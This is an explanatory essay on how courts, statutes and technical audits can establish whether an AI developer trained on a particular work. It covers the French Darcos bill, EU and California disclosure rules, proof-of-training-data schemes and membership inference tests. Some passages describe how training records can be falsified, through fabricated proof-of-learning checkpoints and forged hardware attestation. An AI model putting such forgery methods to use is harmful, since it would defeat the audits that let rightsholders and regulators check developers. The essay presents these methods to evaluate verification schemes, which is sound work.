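In most civil cases the claimant must prove the facts the claim depends on, and loses if the judge remains undecided. An American claimant has to show that a fact is more likely true than not. French law sets no such threshold, and the judge has to be convinced.

Who has the burden of proof matters more when the threshold is high. If a judge had to be 80% sure before accepting a fact, the side with the burden would lose whenever the judge put the chance that the developer used the novel between 20% and 80%. With a threshold just over 50%, that range almost disappears. But a judge who has seen one odd output and some incomplete logs may be unable to estimate the chance at all, and then the side with the burden loses in either country.

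The novelist can do little to improve her evidence, because the training data is private and the EU's AI Act doesn't require the developer's public summary to list individual works. French judges may infer a fact from other facts, but normally only if those are serious, precise and consistent with each other. A single output probably doesn't meet that standard if the model could have learned its content from reviews of the novel, so the developer wins under the default rule.

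### The Darcos bill

In December 2025, after talks between AI companies and rightsholders failed, French senator Laure Darcos and five colleagues filed a bill to help claimants. The version passed by the Sénat, the upper house, is the *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026). It would add Article L. 331-4-1 to the French Intellectual Property Code. In any civil dispute, the court would presume that the provider of an AI model or system had used a protected work if an "indice" (an indication) related to its development, deployment or output made that use plausible. The provider could rebut the presumption by proving that it had not used the work. The presumption in the U.S. Senate's pricing bill, by contrast, covers an agreement between competitors, not the data.

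The Conseil d'État (Council of State), which advises the French parliament on bills, found no constitutional or European obstacle to the bill. Its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026) treats the bill as a rule of evidence, and EU law leaves such rules to member states. To keep the bill a rule of evidence, the Council recommended replacing "exploited" with "used", since exploitation is a legal concept tied to the reproduction right that EU law defines. The presumption therefore covers only the fact of use, and a provider could still argue that the text and data mining exception made the use lawful.

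According to the Council, a single indication is enough, and almost any fact can serve as one, including outputs, expert reports, scientific articles, a provider's public statements and facts that emerge in foreign lawsuits. The law firm Dreyfus adds watermarks, copyright notices and repeated reproduction of distinctive details to the list, but doubts that one isolated similarity would always be enough. The court would have to distinguish copied expression from a shared style or genre.

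A judge should also ask how many times the claimant tried. If a model that never saw the novel has a 1 in 500 chance, on each prompt, of producing something equally suggestive, the chance of at least one such output in 1,000 independent prompts is 1 − (499/500)^1000, or about 86%. If the novelist ran 1,000 prompts and brought only the best result to court, it would be weak evidence, much weaker than if it had come from her first prompt. Dreyfus advises claimants to keep their prompts, settings, dates and model versions, and a court should ask for the failed attempts too.

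If she got the output on an early attempt, the invented name and the two plot details would probably make it plausible that the developer had used the novel, and the developer would have to prove that it hadn't. It could search its stored training data or ask for a court-appointed expert to do so under rules protecting trade secrets. But if the data that the missing logs covered is also gone, neither search could prove this, and the court would have to treat the novel as used.

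The novelist would then have won on use but not yet on infringement. Dreyfus lists a licence or a valid exception among the ways to rebut the presumption, though strictly a company that raises either defence is admitting the use and justifying it. The mining exception requires lawful access, which would be awkward to show for a company that denies having used the book and has no record of where a copy might have come from. The company could therefore lose on both questions because its logs are missing.

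### What happened in parliament

The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 8 April 2026. In June, a committee of the National Assembly, the lower house, left the article unchanged (Assemblée nationale, *Texte de la commission des affaires culturelles et de l'éducation*, 2026). The full Assembly ran out of time to examine it that month, according to Burnod (2026), in *Assemblée nationale*.

The bill returned to the agenda in November with 110 amendments to its single article. On 18 November the committee approved a compromise amendment (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*). The far-right National Rally then filed a series of changes to the compromise, which Burnod (2026, *PPL Darcos*) described as an attempt to slow the debate. The next day the Assembly again ran out of time (Journal du Net, 2026, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*). The full Assembly never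 voted on the compromise, so the bill still has the Senate's wording and is not law.

Several earlier amendments would have changed the result for the novelist. *Amendement n°AC15* (Thevenot, 2026) would have required a body of serious and consistent indications instead of a single indication. French judges already need nearly that much to infer a fact, so the presumption would have added little, and the novelist would probably have lost. She would also have lost under *Amendement n° 11* (Maillard, 2026), which would have barred outputs from triggering the presumption because an output can resemble a work that the developer never used. This is true, but outputs are often the only evidence an outsider can get.

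*Amendement n° 46* (Genetet and Midy, 2026) proposed a narrower limit, under which similarity of style, theme or concept would not be enough by itself. It would exclude a claim based only on a chatbot writing gloomy island stories like hers, but she could still rely on the invented name. This seems the most sensible of the changes. It also partly answers the criticism in the International Center for Law & Economics' *C'est Presumé* that the bill merges different kinds of evidence into a single trigger.

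The committee rejected *Amendement n°AC9* (Bothorel, 2026), which would have lifted the presumption for providers that meet the AI Act's transparency duties. A provider could have met those duties without telling the novelist whether her book was in the data.

### Proving that something did not happen

Opponents say AI providers could not supply the proof the bill would require. In Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), the lawyer Alexandre Rudoni argues that no provider can show that it did not use a particular text "among billions of parameters". *Amendement n°AC4* (Bothorel, 2026) relays a similar objection from the National Bar Council, which considers such proof very difficult or impossible for very large datasets.

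Rudoni is right that the weights alone cannot establish whether the model was trained on the novel, but a developer with its training data would search the data instead. If it searched a complete copy of the dataset for 50 distinctive sentences from the novel and found none, that would be good evidence that the text was absent. Proving that the copy is complete and that there was no second dataset is much harder, and depends on what records the developer kept and whether anyone can verify them.

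Supporters reply that only the developer can do any of this. The Council of State agreed, reasoning that the bill would reduce an imbalance of information and put the two sides on a more equal footing. Under the default rule, a developer can benefit from losing its logs, because they could have been used as evidence against it. The presumption would give developers a reason to keep their logs.

This argument is less fair to companies when applied to past conduct. The Senate's text applies to cases already in court, so a developer could lose over a model it trained years ago, when it had little legal reason to record every book. The objection also has more force for a company that didn't do the original training, such as a small firm that fine-tunes a published model, because it has no way to search the data the original developer used. The Council pointed out that such a firm could bring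 that developer into the case and pass on some or all of the liability. That would help if the developer is a large company with assets in Europe, but not if it is a dissolved start-up.

Rudoni also asks why a presumption is needed when a claimant can already ask the court to appoint an expert. An expert would be enough if the records were complete. But in the novelist's case, the expert might report that 30% of the sources are unknown, and the court would still need a rule for deciding who loses.

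His worry about weak claims is better founded. He fears that courts would presume use from resemblance, which almost any two works of a genre share. But the clause on resemblances that he quotes does not appear in the Senate's text, and the word "plausible" lets judges reject such claims. It is hard to predict how many they would reject.

### The European Parliament's proposal

On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament called for a presumption at EU level. Its resolution asks the European Commission to propose legislation and does not bind courts. Accounts differ on which models the presumption would cover. Osborne Clarke's *EU lawmakers and French senators push for tightening of AI copyright rules* (2026) describes a rebuttable presumption that any generative model on the EU market has used protected works. Music Business Worldwide's *A bill in France would force AI firms to prove they didn't*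 reports that it would apply only to models whose providers fail to meet transparency duties.

On the first account, the novelist might gain nothing. Almost every large language model was trained on some protected works, so a presumption that a model used some would still leave her to prove that the developer used hers. If legislators extended the presumption to each individual work, she would win on the question of use even without the suggestive output.

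On the second account, the result would depend on what the developer had to disclose. A developer can publish an adequate summary of its training content without a log of every book, and in that case the default rule would apply to the novelist again. But the AI Act also requires technical documentation on where the data came from, which a developer that can't account for 30% of its data may have trouble producing. If failing to produce it triggered the presumption, the novelist would win on the question of use.

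### Inspection by court order

American courts leave the burden of proof with the claimant but can make the developer let the claimant inspect its data. The claimant must first file a complaint with enough facts to make the claim plausible. Both sides can then demand relevant evidence from each other through *discovery*, within limits that depend on the evidence's cost and importance to the case. A plausible indication that a work was used therefore gets an American claimant access to evidence, whereas under the Darcos bill the same indication would establish use unless the provider disproved it.

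*The New York Times* and the *Daily News* obtained such access in their lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI gave them two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) through which their lawyers and experts could search its training data for their articles. The newspapers' lawyers wrote in a letter to the court on 20 November 2024 that their side had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month.

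On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the folder structure and original file names. The lawyers wrote that without these, the newspapers could not tell where their articles had gone into OpenAI's models. The newspapers had to redo a week of work. Their lawyers did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the material deliberately, and OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspapers had requested.

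At $400 an hour, 150 hours of expert time would cost $60,000. The New York Times Company reported spending $10.8 million on litigation over generative AI in 2024, which covered far more than the inspection. A novelist with one book could claim at most $150,000 in statutory damages, and only if she had registered the book in time. So she would probably need to join a class action or find a lawyer willing to work for a share of the award.

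If she could pay for an inspection and the developer still had its full dataset, the gaps in the logs would hardly matter, because her expert could search the text itself. Finding the novel there would prove that the developer had copied it. If the data behind the missing logs no longer existed, the developer would probably win, because she would still have the burden of proof. U.S. federal courts can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable, but only if a party failed in a duty to preserve it and meant to deprive the other side of it. That presumption would not apply to a developer that deleted the files in a routine clean-up before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit.

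### The TRAIN Act

The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in July 2025, would let a copyright owner get information about a model's training data before suing. The owner would swear to a good-faith belief that a developer had trained a generative model on the owner's work, and a court clerk would then issue a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence. The developer would have to hand over copies of the training material or records sufficient to identify it "with certainty". If the developer failed to comply, a court would presume it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. An owner who requested a subpoena in bad faith could face sanctions.

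Some French legislators proposed something similar in an amendment filed in the Assemblée nationale. It would have let authors ask a provider how it had used their works in training. If the provider refused or didn't answer within 60 days, the presumption would have applied.

The novelist could easily get a subpoena under the TRAIN Act, because the model output she has supports a good-faith belief that her novel was used in training. If the developer hands over every log it still has, and those logs cover only 70% of the data, they do not identify the training material with certainty. On a literal reading, the developer has not complied, and the court should presume that it copied the novel. She would then probably win on copying, though the developer could still claim fair use. The developer could argue that it has complied, since nobody can produce records that no longer exist. If the court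 agreed, she would have to prove the copying herself, and the developer would have benefited from losing its logs.

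## Training records and how to check them

The novelist's chances depended on the 30% of the training text for which the developer had no logs. The EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013 now make AI developers publish information about their training data, but neither requires a list of individual works. Neither law covers RealPage's rent models, which are not general-purpose or generative, so the government and the monitor have to get the training records for those models under the settlement.

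### The EU's public summary

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of the summary that the AI Act requires. The summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning, and providers of open models are not exempt.

| Part of the template | What the provider discloses |
|---|---|
| Provider and model | Contact details, model version, date of release in the EU, and any existing model it modified |
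| Overall data | Types of data (such as text or images), size within one of three ranges, kinds of content, languages, latest collection date |
| Public datasets | A name and link for each "large" dataset, and a general description of the rest |
| Licensed datasets | Whether it has any, and the type of data |
| Other private datasets | The names of those already publicly known, and a general description of the rest |
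| Crawled data | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the collection period, the kinds of site, and a list of top domains |
| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other products, and which products |
| Synthetic data | The names of any general-purpose models on the market that generated training data, and information about other models it used |
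| Other sources | A description, for example of books it scanned itself |
| Opt-outs | How it respects opt-outs from text and data mining |
| Illegal content | What it did to avoid or remove such content |

The size ranges for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. A developer that used 2 billion tokens therefore ticks the same box as one that used 9 trillion.

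A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used in training. A developer that trained on 5 trillion tokens from public text datasets must name any of those datasets with more than 150 billion tokens. A pirated collection of 200,000 books, at 130,000 tokens each, has 26 billion tokens, so the developer could describe it in general terms without naming it.

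A developer must list the top 10% of the domain names from which its own crawlers collected pages, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that trained on pages from 2 million domains would list 200,000 of them, while a small company would list 1,000. If the large company had used the novelist's personal website, the site would probably be among the 1.8 million domains left out, so its absence from the list would prove very little. If the site did appear, that would be good evidence that the developer had used something from it, but wouldn't show which page.

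This list of domains excludes pages from somebody else's crawl. The template classes Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, as a public dataset, so a developer that gets all its web text there can name the archive and list no domains. This is a serious gap for rightsholders, who can learn little about their own sites from knowing that a developer used Common Crawl.

The AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. Providers of models released in the EU before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If they can't reconstruct some of the information despite their best efforts, they must state and justify the gap.

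Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The office has also opened a whistleblower tool, which could be more useful than the template if a provider deliberately conceals data, because an employee may know about a dataset that appears in no record.

The novelist can't get the office to look for her book, because the notice rules out checking whether a provider used specific content. The office checks whether the provider has filled in the template correctly. The European Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a domain that isn't on the list, but this is voluntary.

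### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 has required developers to post documentation since 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and available to Californians, including free ones, and developers must post again before releasing a substantial modification. The text of the statute, in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets that includes:

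1. their sources or owners
2. how they serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a range
4. the types of data points or labels
5. whether they include data under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. how and why the developer cleaned or modified them
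10. when the data was collected
11. when the developer first used them
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

The law exempts systems used only for security or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal body.

California's questions about copyright and first use go further than the EU template's. If a newspaper opted out of mining on 1 March and the developer first used a dataset in February, the developer must have copied the articles in that version before the opt-out. But a developer could describe its sources as "publicly available websites", and the newspaper would not learn whether its articles were included.

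California's AB 2013 does not specify who enforces it or set a penalty. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law has no compliance mechanism and no provision on trade secrets. California's attorney general could probably sue under the state's unfair competition law, which applies to business practices that violate other laws and allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

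xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against it. It argued, among other things, that the law takes its trade secrets and unconstitutionally compels it to speak. A federal judge refused to block enforcement temporarily, in an order that Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) dates to 4 March 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to reverse that decision on 18 November, and that the court had not published a ruling by 28 November. The free-speech organisation behind the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) filed a brief arguing that the public needs more transparency because large technology companies control the information about how their systems work.

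The trade-secret argument would be strong against a law that demanded an exact recipe for the training data, but it is weaker against one that requires a high-level summary, particularly given how little other companies have disclosed. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's first filings described their data broadly, without details of particular datasets.

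### What developers have published

Compliance in Europe started slowly. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for the public summaries of training content that the EU requires and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from other providers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that was not labelled as one (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026).

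One person scored each document on up to 242 criteria, such as whether it gave the provider's name, and a second person checked the scores. More important criteria had more weight. The transparency score measured the quality of the information, and the usefulness score measured whether people could find, understand and act on it. Apertus, a Swiss public project, got 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Phi-4 got 33% and 25%.

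These scores measure how well a provider filled in the form. Bria, an image-model company, scored 100% on most sections partly because it reported training only on licensed data, for which the template requires little detail. A false claim would have received the same score, because the researchers had no training data to check it against.

More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 on 7 August. It comes from the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong. No provider had listed the specific websites it crawled. Most reported using Common Crawl without naming the version, so a publisher could not look up which of its pages were included. The lab also criticised wording such as Microsoft's that it "may" filter illegal content, because this leaves open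 whether it did.

In its latest count, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries, along with 46 models that the lab thinks need a summary but for which it found none. The summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and the one for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 got C and D+. The summaries for two small models from the developer Pleias got A+ for both. The lab says the AI Office is now investigating compliance with the duty to publish summaries.

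Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, including their training data, and what happens after release. In the 2025 edition the average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, although the questions and the set of companies had changed. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least. A high score doesn't guarantee that a particular record exists, since the AI Accountability Lab could not find EU summaries for four of IBM's Granite models.

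### How an honest record can be wrong

A developer that fills in every field honestly may still repeat its suppliers' mistakes. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of datasets and had error rates above 50%.

*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2024) traced nearly 4,000 datasets back to their sources. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources that restricted commercial use. The 2026 audits of missing licence files and licence laundering found similar problems further along the supply chain.

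Suppose a university collects 10,000 news articles for non-commercial research. Someone uploads half of them under a new name with a permissive licence, and a developer records that name and licence. The record accurately describes what the developer downloaded but doesn't show what the newspapers allowed. To find that out, an auditor would have to trace the original collection, and the new name makes that harder.

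A developer may also unknowingly report synthetic data as human work. For example, it might buy 50,000 worked exercises from a contractor without knowing that the contractor's staff generated the answers with a chatbot whose terms prohibit such use. The developer's records would look complete, and an investigator would need the contractor's accounts or some sign in the text to discover that a chatbot was used.

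Other records may be incomplete. In a copyright case, Meta disclosed that it had trained on only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. A federal judge in California said in September 2026 that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The judge could doubt the number because it was so low, but a figure of 900 issues might have seemed plausible even if the true number was 2,000.

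### Checking a record by repeating the training

An inspector can test a record against the model if the developer saved copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, at intervals during training. Both landlords' rent formulas ended with a = 20 and b = 500, but training on different leases would have produced different intermediate values, which checkpoints would record.

Suppose both weights start at zero. The error is the actual rent minus the predicted rent, and each training step adds 0.0001 × the average of (error × area) to a. On the landlord's own leases, the first step gives a = 0.0001 × (1,500 × 50 + 2,100 × 80) / 2 = 12.15. On the rivals' leases, it gives a = 0.0001 × (1,700 × 60 + 2,500 × 100) / 2 = 17.6. If the landlord claims to have used only their own leases but the first checkpoint has a = 17.6, the claim is false.

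Jia, Yaghini and colleagues developed a procedure of this kind in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), mainly so that a developer could prove it had done the work of training a model. The developer keeps the checkpoints, the order of the data and the settings. The checker repeats some of the training steps that changed the weights most and compares the results with the next checkpoint. The two rarely match exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so the checker has to allow a tolerance.

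Cheats can exploit that tolerance. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Zhang and colleagues took a finished model and fabricated a series of checkpoints leading to it. They altered the inputs slightly so that repeating each step gave a result close enough to the next checkpoint to pass. Fabricating the record took less computation than training the model. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang and colleagues demonstrated further attacks and argued that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

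### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) designed a stricter method in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They call it *proof of training data*, and it tests whether the listed data produced the weights. In outline, it has five parts:

1. **Committing to the data.** The developer computes a *hash* of the training files and code, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in them changes. It gives the hash to the checker, who can later confirm that nobody has altered the files.
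2. **Fixing the randomness.** The starting weights and the order of the data come from a random number that the developer can't choose freely. Otherwise it could secretly train a model on pirated books and present the result as random starting weights.
3. **Saving checkpoints.** These divide the training into segments.
4. **Repeating some segments.** The checker trains from one checkpoint on the listed data and sees whether the result is close to the next.
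5. **Testing for recent memory.** A model usually predicts text it has just trained on better than similar text it has never seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. The checker samples the data listed for each segment and looks for this advantage at the right checkpoint.

The fifth part costs much less than the fourth because the checker only has to run the model, not train it. Repeating 5% of a $100 million training run would cost about $5 million and could still miss falsified segments. If the developer falsified 20 of 100 segments and the checker repeated five at random, the chance of picking at least one false segment would be about 68%. The chance would fall to 5% if the developer falsified only one.

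In experiments, mainly on a version of the language model GPT-2 with 124 million weights, these checks caught a wide range of cheating, including every attack then known against proof-of-learning. They work well against a developer that lists data it never used, because the model shows no sign of having recently memorized that data. A developer might list such data to make a training set look more carefully chosen than it was.

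Most of these laws address the opposite lie, in which the developer leaves data it used off the list. A checker can't test whether the model memorized a book that nobody has mentioned. Repeating a segment of the training might reveal the omission, but only if that segment included the book and the book changed the weights by more than the tolerance. A single novel among billions of tokens might change them by less. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that small additions can escape their checks.

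The method therefore gives good evidence that a developer's list is broadly true, but much weaker evidence that a particular work is absent from the training data. The developer must also show the checker its data and checkpoints, which it may regard as its most valuable secrets.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. A developer could publish hashes of its data and weights, then prove that the stated training procedure turns that data into those weights. The proof covers every step, so the developer can't train on an extra book in a segment that nobody checks.

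The obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image network with 10 million weights, using batches of 16 images, although checking the finished proof takes less than a second. At 15 minutes per step, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and a language model with 100 billion weights is 10,000 times larger.

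*ZKPROV* (2025) ties a language model to a dataset that an authority, such as a hospital, has signed. It handles models with up to 8 billion weights in seconds because it does not prove each training step. The method could help show which dataset the developer claims to have used, but it does not prove that the developer used nothing else.

Even a complete proof of which files a model was trained on would not show that the data was lawful, because a pirated novel can be hashed just as a licensed one can. A proof could in principle show that no training file matches any work on a list of forbidden works. But changing one comma in a file changes its hash, so a useful comparison would also need to detect near-copies.

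Secure hardware adds less overhead. Some processors have a protected mode designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs. In a process called *remote attestation*, the chip hashes the software and signs the hash with a secret key. The software can include hashes of the data and the final weights in the signed record. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran language models on Nvidia's Hopper chips in this mode and found that it slowed most queries by less than 7%, with almost no slowdown for the largest model, which had 70 billion weights. They did not test training, which may slow down more because large runs constantly move data between thousands of chips and must encrypt that traffic.

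Attestation also depends on the security of the chip. *TEE.fail* (2025) showed that an attacker with equipment costing less than $1,000 could read the memory traffic of protected Intel and AMD processors, extract the keys that sign these statements, and forge the statements. This also undermined Nvidia's protected mode. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so the risk is modest when a hospital rents a computer from a cloud company but serious when the developer under investigation owns the data centre. A court should therefore give more weight to an attested record if an independent company controls the machine that produced it.

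Neither approach covers earlier stages of training unless somebody recorded them too. If a company fine-tunes a published model inside a secure chip, the signed record can show which weights it started with, but not what the original developer trained them on.

### What to preserve before training begins

Keeping all the training data may be unlawful under copyright or data protection law. A developer can usually delete the text and keep its hashes and collection records, unless it must preserve the text as evidence for a lawsuit. But if the developer stripped the page numbers from the novel before training, a hash of the novelist's file won't match the stored one. Hashing each paragraph in a standard format, without page numbers or extra spaces, would make a later search more reliable.

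| Preserve | What it helps to establish | Can it be replaced later? |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of all training files and code, lodged with an outsider before training | That the files shown to a court are the original ones | No. A hash made during a lawsuit shows only what the files contain now. |
| The training files, in the order used, where the law allows | Whether a given work or lease was included | Only from an exact copy, such as a named snapshot of a public archive |
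| Each source's address, collection date, licence and any opt-out at the time | Whether access was lawful, and whether the developer followed its EU copyright policy | Partly, from web archives |
| Suppliers' contracts, consents and statements about their use of AI | Rights in private and synthetic data | Partly, if the suppliers kept copies |
| The exact version of any model used as a starting point or to generate data | Which earlier training matters | Sometimes, from download or account logs |
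| Random seeds, settings, and software and chip versions | Whether a checker can repeat the training | Rarely |
| Regular checkpoints | Whether the record fits the model | Only by repeating the training, which requires the files, seeds and settings |
| A random sample of documents kept out of training | How the model treats comparable text it has never seen | Not if the developer trained on everything. Documents collected later may differ in date and subject. |
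| Signed hardware records | Which software and data a protected machine used | No |

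## Testing whether a document was in the training data

If a developer has lost its logs and nobody can verify its other records, the model may be the only evidence left. Membership inference is the statistical test of whether a given item was in the training data. It works because training raises the probability that a model assigns to the text it trains on. The French novelist could measure in minutes how predictable her novel is to the chatbot's model. She would then have to show that the novel is more predictable than it would be to the same model trained without it, which is much harder because no such model exists.

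### Measuring how predictable a text is

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To score a document, a tester takes the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next and averages their logarithms. With the sign reversed, the result is called the *loss*:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8, which makes the loss 1.15. If training on the sentence raises the third probability to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.80. Most of these tests need the probabilities themselves, so the tester must have either the model's weights or an online service that discloses the probabilities, rather than a chatbot that returns only text.

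In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) introduced the test for machine learning. They used only the predictions of models trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services. One of their datasets came from hospital discharges, where merely revealing that someone's record is included can be sensitive.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines the task as a game. A referee trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the tester an item from the training data or a new item from the same source. The tester has to say which it is. Because both kinds of item come from the same source, the tester can't win by spotting some other difference between them.

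The simplest strategy is to report every item with a low loss as used in training. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on an image classifier, it was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable. Loss also depends on how easy an item is to predict. A standard copyright notice has a low loss whether or not the developer used that particular copy, and an experimental poem may have a high loss even after training.

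### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues dealt with this by measuring how difficult each item is. Their *likelihood-ratio attack* has three steps:

1. Train many *reference models* on random samples of similar data, half of them with the item and half without it.
2. Score the item with every reference model, and fit one bell curve to the scores from each half.
3. Score the item with the model under investigation, and calculate how likely that score is under each curve.

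The result is the ratio of the two likelihoods:

Λ = p(score | trained with the item) / p(score | trained without it)

Suppose reference models trained with the novelist's first chapter have an average loss of 3.00 on it, and those trained without it have an average of 3.10. Both curves have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the chatbot's model has a loss of 3.00, the ratio is e² ≈ 7.4, so this score is 7.4 times as likely if the developer used the chapter as if it didn't. If the loss is 3.05, the ratio is 1, and the score isn't evidence either way. When the curves are accurate, no other test based on the same score detects more used items at the same false positive rate (the share of unused items wrongly reported as used).

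Using 256 reference models, Carlini and colleagues detected 8.4% of the training images in one standard collection at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Shokri and colleagues' earlier method detected 0.3%. On a small language model trained on the same text 20 times, Carlini and colleagues' method detected 1.4%.

Training 256 image models at six minutes each takes about a day. If a language model cost $100 million to train, training 128 reference models like it would cost $12.8 billion. A cheaper variant uses only reference models trained without the item, so the same models can be used to test any number of items, but someone still has to train them. The tester also needs a large supply of text similar to the developer's training data.

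### Early successes and what caused them

Researchers therefore looked for tests of language models that need no reference models. Some tests adjust the loss for how well an ordinary compression program can shrink the text, and others use only the least predictable tokens. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) counted at least ten new methods in 2024. Many seemed to work well, and several had a reported *AUC* of around 0.8. The AUC, a common measure of success, is the chance that a test ranks a randomly chosen training document above a randomly chosen document that wasn't used in training. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

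Most of these researchers had not trained the models themselves, so they had to guess which documents developers had used. They typically assumed that old documents were in the training data and that documents published after the model's training were not. One popular collection, WikiMIA, uses Wikipedia articles on events before 2017 as the old documents and articles on events after the start of 2023 as the new ones.

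In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried to distinguish documents used in training from those that weren't, without consulting any language model. At a 5% false positive rate on WikiMIA, a collection of articles, the best published test detected 43.2% of the articles used in training. A simple program that looked only at which words each article contained detected 94.7%, and one that checked only the dates mentioned in the text detected 52.3%. Programs of this kind beat the best published test on all eight collections they examined.

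The clues could be simple. In a collection of scientific papers, a paper that cited nothing from 2022 or later was almost certainly old, and so almost certainly "used". Even a one-month gap made a difference. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from the month before to contain terms such as "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that March. Meeus and colleagues found similar differences in six collections, which more than ten papers had used to evaluate their tests.

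These findings make the reported success rates useless as evidence that the tests work, although the tests may still detect something. A newspaper that compared its articles from 2022 and 2026 would have the same problem in court. If the model predicted the older articles better, the reason might be that its training data included other people's accounts of the same events.

### Results from fairer comparisons

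*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) evaluates five tests on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published the training data and kept some documents out of training. On models with up to 12 billion weights, the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing, stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code.

Duan and colleagues suggest two main reasons why it is hard to tell whether a document was in the training data. First, developers usually train on each document about once, among billions of others, so a single document leaves little trace. Second, unused documents overlap heavily with used ones. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in an unused Wikipedia article appeared somewhere in the training data.

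Two years later, the newer tests did no better. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared text that a partly trained copy of each model had already seen with text that came later in the same shuffled sequence. The two groups therefore differed only by chance, and programs that used only the words couldn't separate them. None of six published tests had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on any Pythia model from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights.

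Tests with reference models do somewhat better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion weights and used 128 of them in each attack. When they trained the models in the usual way, with one pass over the data, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. Of the 1,000 documents that the attack most confidently classified as training data for one model, 287 were not in the training data, compared with half of all the documents tested.

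The best evidence so far comes from an experiment on OLMo 2, a language model whose weights, training data and data order were published by the Allen Institute for AI. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last stage of general training, on 50 billion tokens, for the version with 1 billion weights. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty. A coin flip decided which document in each pair replaced some of the original training text and which stayed out. The institute's own model had trained on the same data in the same order apart from these replacements, so it was nearly the ideal reference model, which a real claimant never has.

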